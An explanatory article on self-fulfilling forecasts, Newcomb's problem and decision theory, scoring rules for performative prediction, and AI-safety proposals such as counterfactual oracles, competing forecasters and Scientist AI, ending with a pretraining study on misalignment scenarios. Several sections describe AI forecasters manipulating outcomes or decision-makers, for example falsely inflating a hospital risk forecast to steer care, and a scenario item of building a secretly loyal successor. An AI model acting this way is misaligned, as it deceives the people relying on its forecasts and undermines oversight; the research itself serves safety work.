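# Self-fulfilling predictions and acausal reasoning in decision theory

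## Two ways a forecast can depend on the choice it forecasts

A self-fulfilling prediction is a forecast that comes true because people hear it or believe it. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she believes and wants, must consider such forecasts because people forecast choices. An agent who is still deciding usually has some expectation about what she will do, and other people may have one too. Some of these expectations change her choice. Others match her choice without influencing it, because they come from the same facts and reasoning that produce it. Acausal reasoning treats such a match as relevant to what the agent should do, even though her choice has no effect on the forecast.

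A little vocabulary is enough to start with. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, so that someone who thinks rain exactly as likely as heads on a fair coin has credence 0.5 in rain. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the agent's credence in it. If she has credence 0.3 that a ticket pays 10 dollars and otherwise expects nothing from it, the ticket is worth 3 dollars to her. (The examples below all assume that utility goes up in step with money or points.)

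### Forecasts that people hear

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and illustrated it with a story about a bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is healthy and can pay out much of its money quickly. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens other depositors, and by Thursday the bank is insolvent. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict about its return. The bank is fictitious, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook article, points out, but Merton meant it to represent hundreds of real banks that failed in the 1930s.

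In such cases, p is the probability that a forecaster announces for an event, and f(p) is the event's probability once p is public. The function f is called the response function. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses this term for the relation between a prediction and the outcome it causes. For the comet, f is constant because announcements don't affect the probability of its return. For the bank, f rises with p because a more alarming forecast leads more people to withdraw their money.

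A forecast p is self-consistent if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still right after everyone has heard it. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of f. In a simplified version of Merton's story, the bank survives if everyone is sure it will survive and fails if everyone is sure it will fail, so 0 and 1 are both fixed points. A forecast that comes true can therefore be poor evidence that the forecaster knew anything. Merton complained that someone who predicts a collapse will cite it as proof of having been right all along.

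Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a version with numbers. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank, and readers take the figure into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

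The product on the right is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the self-consistent forecasts. Publishing any other figure strictly between 0 and 1 makes the probability differ from that figure. If the newspaper publishes 0.3, the chance of a run becomes 0.246, and if it publishes 0.8, the chance becomes 0.821. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9, though the difference matters to the bank's owners. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) treats having several self-consistent forecasts as the usual situation, because requiring that a value still hold after its announcement is a weak condition.

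Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy is narrower than f(p) = p, because it requires the prophecy to start out false and then become true through people's reaction to it. A self-consistent forecast only has to turn out right once it is announced, whatever would have happened if the forecaster had kept quiet.

A self-defeating forecast becomes false because someone announces or believes it. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, a traffic service forecasts a clear road, and drivers then switch to that road and fill it. Suppose that announcing a probability p of a jam makes the actual probability f(p) = 1 − p. Announcing 0.1 then produces a jam with probability 0.9, and only a forecast of 0.5 matches the probability it produces. Economists proved in 1954 that at least one such self-consistent forecast always exists if f is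 continuous. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines "self-defeating" more broadly, to cover any forecast that differs from the probabilities it brings about. The newspaper's 0.3 would count under that definition, although it misses by only about five points.

The audience can be a single person. In another of Merton's examples, a student who is convinced that he will fail an exam worries instead of studying, and fails. He is the forecaster, the listener and the person whose behaviour the forecast affects. The forecast can also concern the choice itself. An agent's act credence is her credence that she will perform an act she is still deciding about. If her act credence influences what she does, it has a response function, as a newspaper's forecast does.

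### Forecasts that the chooser never hears

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, whose work Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell, distinguished public predictions from private ones, which cannot change events. Newcomb's problem is the standard reason for thinking that private predictions can still matter to someone making a choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

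An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds 1,000 dollars. The other is opaque and holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before she came in, a predictor forecast her choice, put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was "one box", left it empty if the forecast was "both", and sealed it. She knows all this but does not know what the forecast was. In the version that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019) presents, the predictor is 99% accurate. In dollars, she gets:

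| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| She takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The forecast determines how much money is in the box, but it has no influence on her choice. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws the situation as a causal diagram. The diagram has no arrow from her act to the prediction, because the prediction came earlier, and no arrow from the prediction to her act, because she doesn't know what it was. The two are connected through earlier causes, which include the way she makes decisions and facts about her that the predictor can use, such as her age or education. If someone had secretly swapped the forecast for its opposite, she would have made the same choice. In the bank's case, a different forecast would have changed how many people came to the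 counter.

What an agent should do depends on how the expected utility of an act is calculated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a simpler case, in which a student decides not to study because she thinks the effort would be wasted whether she is going to pass or fail. Everyone agrees that this is a mistake, because studying makes passing more likely. The credences in the calculation must therefore be able to vary with the act. But a state can be more likely given an act either because the act is evidence for the state or because the act helps to cause it. Studying is both evidence for passing and a cause of it, whereas the choice in Newcomb's problem is evidence for what was predicted but does not cause the prediction.

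Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. It uses credences conditional on the act:

$$EU_{E}(A) = \sum_i Cr(S_i \mid A)\; U(A \wedge S_i)$$

The S<sub>i</sub> are the possible states of the world (here, the opaque box is full or it is empty), U(A ∧ S<sub>i</sub>) is the utility of doing A in that state, and Cr(S<sub>i</sub> | A) is the agent's credence in the state on the supposition that she in fact does A. With a 99% accurate predictor the sums are:

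- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So an agent who follows EDT takes one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. The formula looks almost the same. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* marks the difference with a double stroke:

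$$EU_{C}(A) = \sum_i Cr(S_i \,/\!/\, A)\; U(A \wedge S_i)$$

Cr(S<sub>i</sub> // A) is her credence that S<sub>i</sub> would hold if she were to do A, holding fixed whatever A cannot influence. Her choice cannot influence what is in the opaque box, so her credence q that it is full is the same in both calculations. Taking only the opaque box is worth 1,000,000q. Taking both boxes is worth 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which simplifies to 1,000,000q + 1,000. Taking both is therefore worth 1,000 more whatever q is, so an agent who follows CDT never needs to work out q.

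The value of q depends on her credence that she will take one box. If that credence is c, then q = 0.99c + 0.01(1 − c). If she is certain that she will take both, q is 0.01 and she expects 11,000 dollars. If she is certain that she will take one, q is 0.99 and she expects 990,000 dollars, but she also calculates that taking both would bring 991,000. So she can agree with a follower of EDT about how much one-boxers and two-boxers can expect to win, but they disagree about whether she should base her choice on those amounts.

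The case for taking one box is mostly that record. Nearly everyone who takes one box gets a million, and nearly everyone who takes both gets a thousand. To see the case for taking both, imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will want her to take both whether the box is full or empty. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds the uncomfortable consequence that a follower of EDT would pay, say, 500 not to learn what is in the box. Once she had seen the contents, her choice could give her no more evidence about them, so she would take both. But before she looks, she treats taking both as a sign that the box is empty.

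Two-boxers answer the argument from the record with another case from the same chapter. There are two buttons, labelled "dark" and "blonde". Pressing the one that matches your hair gets you a thousand if your hair is dark and a million if it is blonde. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" gets rich, but a dark-haired person would gain nothing by copying them. This is a good reply if the predictor bases the prediction on a trait that deliberation doesn't change, like hair colour, but it seems weaker if the prediction is based on how people deliberate.

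Sjölander models this dependence explicitly, from the standpoint of a policymaker who could get a whole population to follow one decision theory. Δ is the amount by which instilling CDT rather than EDT raises the probability that the predictor forecasts "both". The CDT population is richer on average only if Δ is below the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 0.001. If the predictor uses only age and education, Δ is 0 and the CDT population is richer. If the predictor can detect the decision theory itself, Δ can be close to 1, in which case the EDT population is far richer.

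This doesn't settle what to do once the box is sealed. A causal decision theorist can accept that it would have been rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box while that could still influence the predictor, and maintain that taking both is the rational act now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this position, which holds that the problem simply rewards irrationality. Professional philosophers were divided in a 2020 survey, with 39.0% favouring both boxes and 31.2% favouring one.

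The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate, so the problem can't be dismissed just because no near-perfect predictor exists. Let a be the predictor's accuracy. EDT favours one box when 1,000,000a exceeds 1,000,000(1 − a) + 1,000, which happens when a is above 0.5005. The philosopher David Lewis (1979) derived this threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* and argued that several other features people had thought essential are not. The forecast need not come before the choice, as long as it is causally independent of it. Nobody even has to believe the forecast or think of it as one, provided the million depends on some process that could have been used to predict the choice. Recent work also supports the claim that more accurate predictors are possible. Sceptics about Newcomb's problem have asked for a fully described case in which a rational chooser would have the credences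 the problem needs, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) responds with a detailed account of how a predictor could achieve significant accuracy.

### The twin as predictor

Lewis's favourite predictive process was a replica of the agent, placed in the same situation. The most readily available replica is another person who thinks much as she does, and this turns Newcomb's problem into a familiar game. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs used here, the first player gets:

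| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 5 | 1 |

The game is symmetric, so each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the players also reason alike and know it. They have no contact, so neither choice affects the other, but each choice is strong evidence about the other. When two choices match because the agents use the same or similar reasoning, the match is called a logical correlation.

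Let a be her credence that the twin will choose as she does, whichever way she chooses. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 3a and defecting is worth 5(1 − a) + a. At a = 0.99, cooperating is worth 2.97 and defecting 1.04, and cooperating is better whenever a is above 5/7, or about 0.71. For CDT, let q be her credence that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), so defecting is better by 1 + q, whatever the value of q.

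The twin's choice corresponds to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, the twin's cooperation to the full box, and defecting to taking the extra thousand. Lewis described the game as "two Newcomb Problems side by side, one per prisoner". With the payoffs above, the outcomes have the same order as in Newcomb's problem, but the gaps between them differ. In Newcomb's problem the extra thousand is the same whether the opaque box is full or empty, while here defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. A top payoff of 4 would make the gain 1 point in both cases and lower EDT's threshold from 5/7 to 2/3. Neither argument depends on the difference in gains.

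The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports an objection by the philosopher Susan Hurley to treating the two problems as the same. She argues that each prisoner knows the other is a rational player who ranks the outcomes in the corresponding way, and that this may make joint action possible for them. Someone choosing between sealed boxes has no such partner in the predictor. If Hurley is right, some of the appeal of cooperating with a twin has nothing to do with evidence, and intuitions about the twin case cannot simply be carried over to the boxes.

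These cases leave three questions open. The first is whether an agent can hold a forecast of her own choice while she is still making it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) observes that deciding and predicting both give a person a view of her future, but that a decision rests on her reasons for acting and a prediction on evidence of what is likely. Someone who learns that neuroscientists will use a chip in her brain to send her for a walk at lunchtime can predict the walk without having decided to take it. It is less clear what happens to the prediction when the decision is hers.

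Even if an agent can forecast her own choice, it is unclear whether she may act on that forecast. Merton's student correctly believes that he will fail, but the opposite belief might have proved just as correct. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who is certain that she will take one box still has a reason, according to CDT, to take two.

The twin is in the next room, but EDT's calculation does not depend on the distance. Functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent chooses as if setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is computed, also leads her to cooperate with an exact twin. If either theory's reasoning is sound, it might extend to strangers too far away ever to exchange a signal with her, and even to acausal trade, in which each party helps the other because it predicts that the other will do the same, with no contact between them.

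## Published forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people can react to a public forecast in ways that make it false. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces a long debate back to this claim. The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar argument and called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the prince whose father fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it.

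When a published forecast changes the outcome, repeatedly correcting it seems never to make it accurate. In the earlier traffic example, a forecast of 0.1 makes the probability of a jam 0.9. If the service corrects its forecast to 0.9, drivers stay away and the probability falls back to 0.1, so the new forecast is as wrong as the old one.

Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1954, and the economist Herbert Simon published a similar answer the same year. A forecaster who knows how people respond can look directly for a p with f(p) = p. If f is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, at least one such p exists. To see why, let d(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the event's probability exceeds the forecast. At p = 0, d can't be negative because f(0) is a probability, and at p = 1 it can't be positive because f(1) is at most 1. Since d is continuous, it must equal 0 for some p in the interval,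 and that p is a self-consistent forecast. With more than two outcomes, the forecast is a list of probabilities, and a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, replaces this argument.

Without continuity there may be no such forecast. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the forecast for them is 70% or lower, they go without and their risk is 90%. If the forecast is any higher, they get the care and their risk is 20%. Every possible forecast is wrong. (An agent who always does the opposite of what she hears predicted creates the same kind of jump.)

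Perdomo proves that even with such jumps, a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can pass a wide range of statistical checks, up to a small error. The forecaster doesn't need to know the response function, because she can learn from the outcomes that her forecasts produce. But passing these checks may be of little use, as the hospital example shows. Suppose the hospital tells five patients in seven that their risk is 70%, and the other two that it is 70.1%. Those told 70% get no extra care and 90% of them die, while 20% of the other group die. Overall, 70% die, so the forecasts are almost exactly right on average, but they are 20 percentage points too low for the first group and about 50 too high for the second.

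A forecast can also be self-consistent but uninformative. Perdomo constructs a case in which the forecasts pass every check but explain none of the variation in outcomes. The same problem can arise under the response function f(p) = p, where every forecast fulfils itself. Announcing 0.5 is accurate because it gives the event a probability of 0.5, but it leaves the outcome as uncertain as possible. Announcing 0 or 1 would be just as self-consistent and would let everyone know the outcome in advance.

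### When several forecasts would come true

The 1954 proofs left open what to do when f(p) = p has more than one solution. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Jobst Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an AI oracle, a system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. In this example the self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9.

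The self-fulfilling forecasts are not equally robust. With the response function Heitzig uses, announcing 0.4 gives the startup a 0.31 chance. Announcing 0.31 lowers the chance to 0.23, announcing 0.23 lowers it to 0.17, and further corrections lead down to 0.1. Any starting figure above 0.8 leads to 0.9. The oracle stays at 0.8 only if it announces exactly that figure.

The founder would much rather hear 0.9 than 0.1, but accuracy gives the oracle no reason to choose one over the other, just as it gave the newspaper none. Heitzig worries that the oracle could learn to exploit any rule it uses to pick one, steering the world towards outcomes it prefers. An agent who can choose among several self-consistent beliefs about her own future has a similar freedom, but she is entitled to steer that future.

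### What accuracy scores reward

A forecaster who cares only about accuracy does not always end up at a self-consistent forecast.

Take an event with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.6. Suppose the forecaster's loss is the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This quadratic rule is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest reporting is optimal when the report does not affect the outcome. Here the report does affect it, and her expected loss is

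$$f(p)\,(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2 = 0.30 - 0.1p$$

The loss falls steadily as p rises, so her best report is 1. The event then has probability 0.8, so she has reported a certainty she doesn't believe, and she expects a better score for it than for an honest report.

Rewriting the expected loss shows where the gain comes from:

$$\text{expected loss} = (f(p)-p)^2 + f(p)\,(1-f(p))$$

The squared term measures how far the forecast is from the event's probability, and the other term measures the uncertainty that remains in the event, which is largest at a probability of 0.5. Reporting 0.6 gives 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Reporting 1 gives 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, which is lower because the exaggeration has made the event easier to predict. If her report could not affect the event, she could reduce only the squared term, and she would minimise it by reporting honestly.

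The same thing happens on a small scale at almost any self-consistent forecast. If a forecaster moves her report from a self-consistent 0.6 to 0.62, the event's probability rises to 0.61. The miss adds only 0.0001 to her expected penalty, because the rule squares it, while the reduced uncertainty about the event subtracts 0.0021. The incentive to move away from the self-consistent forecast disappears only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the self-consistent forecast is 0.5.

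Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is a problem with proper scoring rules in general. For any strictly proper rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function for which that forecast is the only self-consistent one but another forecast scores better. They also show that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is the best one to report.

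The more strongly forecasts influence the event, the further the best report can be from the true probability. Let L be the steepest slope of f. Under the quadratic rule with two outcomes, the report's error is at most L times its distance from 0.5. In the example above, that limit is 0.25 and the actual error is 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear response functions. The average Euclidean distance from the best report was 0.10 to the true distribution and 0.15 to the self-consistent forecast. These are toy cases, but the errors are too large for anyone acting on the forecast to ignore.

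A different scoring rule can help when there are only two outcomes. For any limit on the slope of f and any tolerance, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a rule under which the best report is within that tolerance of the truth. But the stakes under this rule vary enormously across the range of forecasts. In their illustration, an expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect, which grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. An AI system trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high.

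No proper scoring rule can do this with three or more outcomes. Some error remains possible under any rule, and when influence is weak, that error shrinks no faster than in proportion to L. Even the two-outcome rule makes the forecaster always prefer either the lowest or the highest self-consistent forecast. A newspaper's AI rewarded this way would publish roughly 0.1 or 0.9 as the chance of a bank run, depending on the rule, and never 0.6.

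### Stable and optimal forecasts

Researchers in machine learning call a prediction performative if it affects the outcomes it predicts. A forecast is performatively stable if, with the outcomes it produces held fixed, no other forecast would fit them better. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when every forecast is scored against the outcomes it would itself produce. In the example above, 0.6 is the stable forecast and 1 is the optimal one. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones.

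Ordinary retraining tends to produce a stable forecast. A company deploys a forecasting model, collects the outcomes, fits the model to them and deploys it again. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, a first forecast of 0.2 leads to 0.4, then 0.5, then 0.55, approaching 0.6. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, value stability because it ends the "cat-and-mouse game" of updating a model after its deployment has made it out of date. But retraining doesn't always settle, and in the intensive-care unit it would move the forecast back and forth across the 70% threshold for ever.

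It therefore matters a good deal whether an AI forecaster searches for the highest-scoring report or only fits past outcomes. The forum post *Predictors as Agents* argued that a powerful enough predictor will choose whichever self-fulfilling prediction is easiest to get right, even if it was trained only to predict. In its example, a paranoid employee asks the system about a colleague. Predicting either a quarrel or a reconciliation would bring it about, so the system picks the one that is simpler to predict.

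The author has since withdrawn the argument. Suppose the model predicts outcome A with probability 70% and outcome B with probability 30%, and either would come true if predicted. The resulting data are 70% A and 30% B, so training leaves these probabilities unchanged. The model will get better at describing both outcomes, but training won't make it predict B more often just because B is easier to describe.

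That correction is convincing for a model that only fits the data it receives, but Hudson lists other ways a system could come to choose its forecasts for their effects. It might learn to search over possible reports for the one with the best expected score. Developers might keep whichever of several models scored best after deployment, and competition between companies could select models in the same way. Habits learned on historical data might also carry over badly to a setting where the forecast affects the outcome. Hudson presents these as possibilities and doesn't measure how often they occur, but they are enough to explain why people have tried to design systems without the incentive.

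### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed rewarding an oracle only for answers that nobody reads. Someone asks their counterfactual oracle to predict a quantity, such as a company's profit. On rare occasions a random event, which they call an erasure, hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the real figure, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read the answer. It therefore can't gain anything by influencing its readers, and its best policy is to report what it would expect if the answer stayed hidden.

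Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. For a company that would have made 6, it learned to forecast 6, and publishing that figure raised the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent forecast for this company is 10.5, but the training did not reward the network for finding it.

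Heitzig objects that the counterfactual question is about the wrong situation. The founder knows when she asks that she will read the answer, so learning how her startup would do if she never read it doesn't tell her how the startup will actually do.

This seems right for the founder, but some people want to know what would happen without the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes for self-defeating answers. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues mention a forecast of a disease's spread that prompts drastic public health measures and so looks mistaken in hindsight. A health ministry deciding whether to act will find a forecast that assumes no action more useful than one that already takes its action into account, even though acting will make the first forecast wrong.

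Even for the ministry, the erased cases have to resemble the ones it cares about. If the question is whether a treatment will work, someone has to carry out the treatment when the answer is erased, or the score will measure nothing. Nobody may respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would foresee this and forecast a world that the second one's answer had changed.

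### Forecasters who compete

A forecast usually affects events because somebody acts on it. For a given action, the forecast has no further influence on the outcome, so one could ask what would happen under each available action and then choose between the actions.

The forecaster still influences which action people take. In the intensive-care unit, an honest forecaster reports a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. The outcome is easier to predict without the care, because its variance is 0.09 rather than 0.16. The forecaster therefore expects a better score if the hospital withholds the care. It can cause this by reporting a risk above 90% for patients who receive care. The hospital then withholds it, so nobody finds out that the forecast was false. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that a single forecaster will sometimes have such an incentive under any scoring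 rule that treats all actions and outcomes alike, if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

Hudson's remedy is to question two forecasters and pay each the difference between its own score and the other's. For any action the hospital takes, each forecaster still does best by reporting honestly, because it cannot affect the other's score. Steering the hospital towards a more predictable action would raise both scores equally and leave the difference unchanged. When the two disagree about an action, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast. Suppose one falsely claims a 95% risk with extra care and the other honestly reports 20%. The hospital gives the extra care, and the expected loss is 0.72 for the dishonest forecaster and 0.16 for the honest one. An overly optimistic forecast does no better, since the hospital would act on it and the outcomes would show it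 was wrong.

Hudson proves that when two forecasters compete under zero-sum scoring and neither can gain by changing its report alone, the decision-maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Within the class of scoring rules that treat actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring achieves this. Hudson also trained small networks to advise a simulated decision-maker with eight possible actions. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the action taken because they influenced the choice towards predictable actions, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply. With competition, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's utility kept rising.

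The proofs assume that the forecasters have the same information, a limitation Hudson explains in a companion post, *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*. If one forecaster knows nothing and calls every outcome equally likely, its score is the same whatever happens. Subtracting that constant from the better-informed forecaster's score doesn't change its incentives, so it again has an incentive to steer the outcome. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would work with private information and now doubts that one exists.

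Two copies of the same model would have the same information, but the result would then depend on the model's decision theory. A copy that follows CDT treats its twin's report as fixed and tries to score higher. A copy that takes its own report as evidence of what its twin will report has no reason to try, because it expects their scores to be equal whatever it says. The logical correlation that favors cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma would remove the incentive to report honestly here. Hudson considers it an open problem to ensure that models reason causally and keep doing so.

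### Answering with a set

Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers will influence people, since that is why they ask, and tries to remove the oracle's freedom to choose which self-consistent answer to give. The oracle uses a rule fixed in advance to report a set C of probabilities instead of a single one.

This requires a response function for sets. Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle announces the set C, and f(∅) the probability if it declines to answer. In the startup example, f(∅) is 0.4. Announcing a set with one member has the same effect as announcing that number. Announcing a wider range unsettles people and moves the probability of success back towards 0.4.

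An obvious requirement is that f(C) should lie in C, so that whatever happens is among the values announced. But this is too weak. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both satisfy it, so the oracle would still have a choice, and the useless answer "somewhere between 0 and 1" satisfies it as well. Heitzig asks for more. Someone who hears C may narrow it down to a smaller set C′ and act on that. The answer should still hold if she does, and it should not contain any value that no such narrowing would produce. In symbols,

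$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}$$

The oracle reports the smallest set with this property, meaning the one contained in all the others. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that this set exists, because enlarging C can only enlarge the collection on the right. Unlike the 1954 proofs, this argument doesn't require f to be continuous.

To approach it, the oracle can start with nothing and keep adding responses:

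1. The empty set has only itself as a subset, so the first step gives {0.40}.
2. People might ignore the answer or act on 0.40. The responses are 0.40 and 0.31, so the set becomes {0.40, 0.31}.
3. They might now also act on 0.31 alone, which leads to 0.23, or on both values together, which leads to 0.27. The set becomes {0.40, 0.31, 0.27, 0.23}.

The process continues, and the set must include the limits that its members approach. For the startup, Heitzig's calculation on a fine grid ends with all values from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated values up to 0.40. The set contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. Without a published forecast, the startup would be at 0.4, which is below the threshold at 0.8, so the responses fall and never reach the optimistic forecasts.

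If the oracle may report only intervals, the answer is often simpler. Suppose a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success, small changes in the forecast have small effects, and announcing a range never provokes a response outside the responses to the single values in it. The answer then runs from the probability under silence to the self-consistent forecast that repeated correction would reach from there. With the startup's response to single forecasts, that would be 0.1 to 0.4. (The full example breaks the condition about ranges, because uncertainty itself pulls the outcome towards 0.4.)

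The oracle has no choice left to make, but its designers can choose where the process starts. If they start it from 0.4 and all three self-consistent forecasts, the result is the interval from 0.10 to 0.90. Heitzig presents this as a more even-handed alternative and leaves open which is better. The smaller answer depends heavily on what would happen if the oracle stayed silent. If that value had been 0.85 instead of 0.4, the interval rule would have pointed to 0.9. The larger answer doesn't favour any of the forecasts, but it gives the founder very little to plan with. The oracle also needs good estimates of how people would respond to many different answers, but it only observes their response to the one it gives.

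### A forecaster with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system called Scientist AI with a safeguard built into its training. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates how probable a statement is given a fixed set of data. The training process may not reward, rank or select a Predictor for anything that happens because of its answers, so developers may not choose between saved versions of the model by comparing their accuracy after deployment. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the behavior this is meant to prevent with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. A forecaster that is never rewarded for being right about the effects of its forecasts has no incentive to learn to influence outcomes this way.

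Such a Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks, "How likely is this event if the system is made to announce q?" The announcement then counts as an outside intervention and gives no evidence about the past. The question has a definite answer for each q, and the Predictor doesn't need to find a fixed point. A separate program, the Scaffold, looks for a q that equals the Predictor's answer for that q. If there are several, it chooses by written criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. If there are none, it can announce the q that comes closest to matching.

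In the bank example, a criterion of this kind would presumably favour publishing 0.1 over 0.9. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this choice has consequences, and they want it to be in code that people can read instead of in a trained network. Heitzig proposes the smallest self-consistent set as a criterion that would leave no choice to the Scaffold.

The Scaffold can also withhold a forecast if the risk of harm from releasing it exceeds the risk from withholding it by too much. But withholding a forecast also has effects. For example, depositors who know that the system withholds alarming forecasts about banks may be alarmed when a forecast is missing.

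Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm despite these checks. The bound is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with about the same training loss. The second is the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue informally that both numbers are small, because serious harm of the kind they consider would take many coordinated errors, which are rare among random Predictors and which nothing in the training would favour. The bound doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, or from several Predictors whose forecasts affect one another. In the introduction to the interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Rob Wiblin mentions critics who doubt that the approach would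 be as sound in practice as in theory and think it may arrive too late to matter.

### Training AI on predictions about AI

Scientist AI's training data would record most text as something a particular person wrote, leaving open whether it is true. This is partly to keep the Predictor from imitating what it reads. Ordinary language models learn to continue text of all kinds, including many predictions that AI systems will deceive people, seek power or resist being shut down. If models pick up such behaviour from these predictions during training, the predictions help to fulfil themselves, even if no reader believes them and acts on them.

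Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). The "unfiltered" model learned from ordinary web text. For the "filtered" model, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the main training data. The other two models learned from the unfiltered text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well. The documents were written in formats such as news articles, research papers and stories, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

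The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. A typical scenario asks the AI to design its successor, and the misaligned choice is to make the successor secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. They had based 2,671 scenarios on articles and similar sources, and written thousands of the invented documents to match each one. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

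| Model | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

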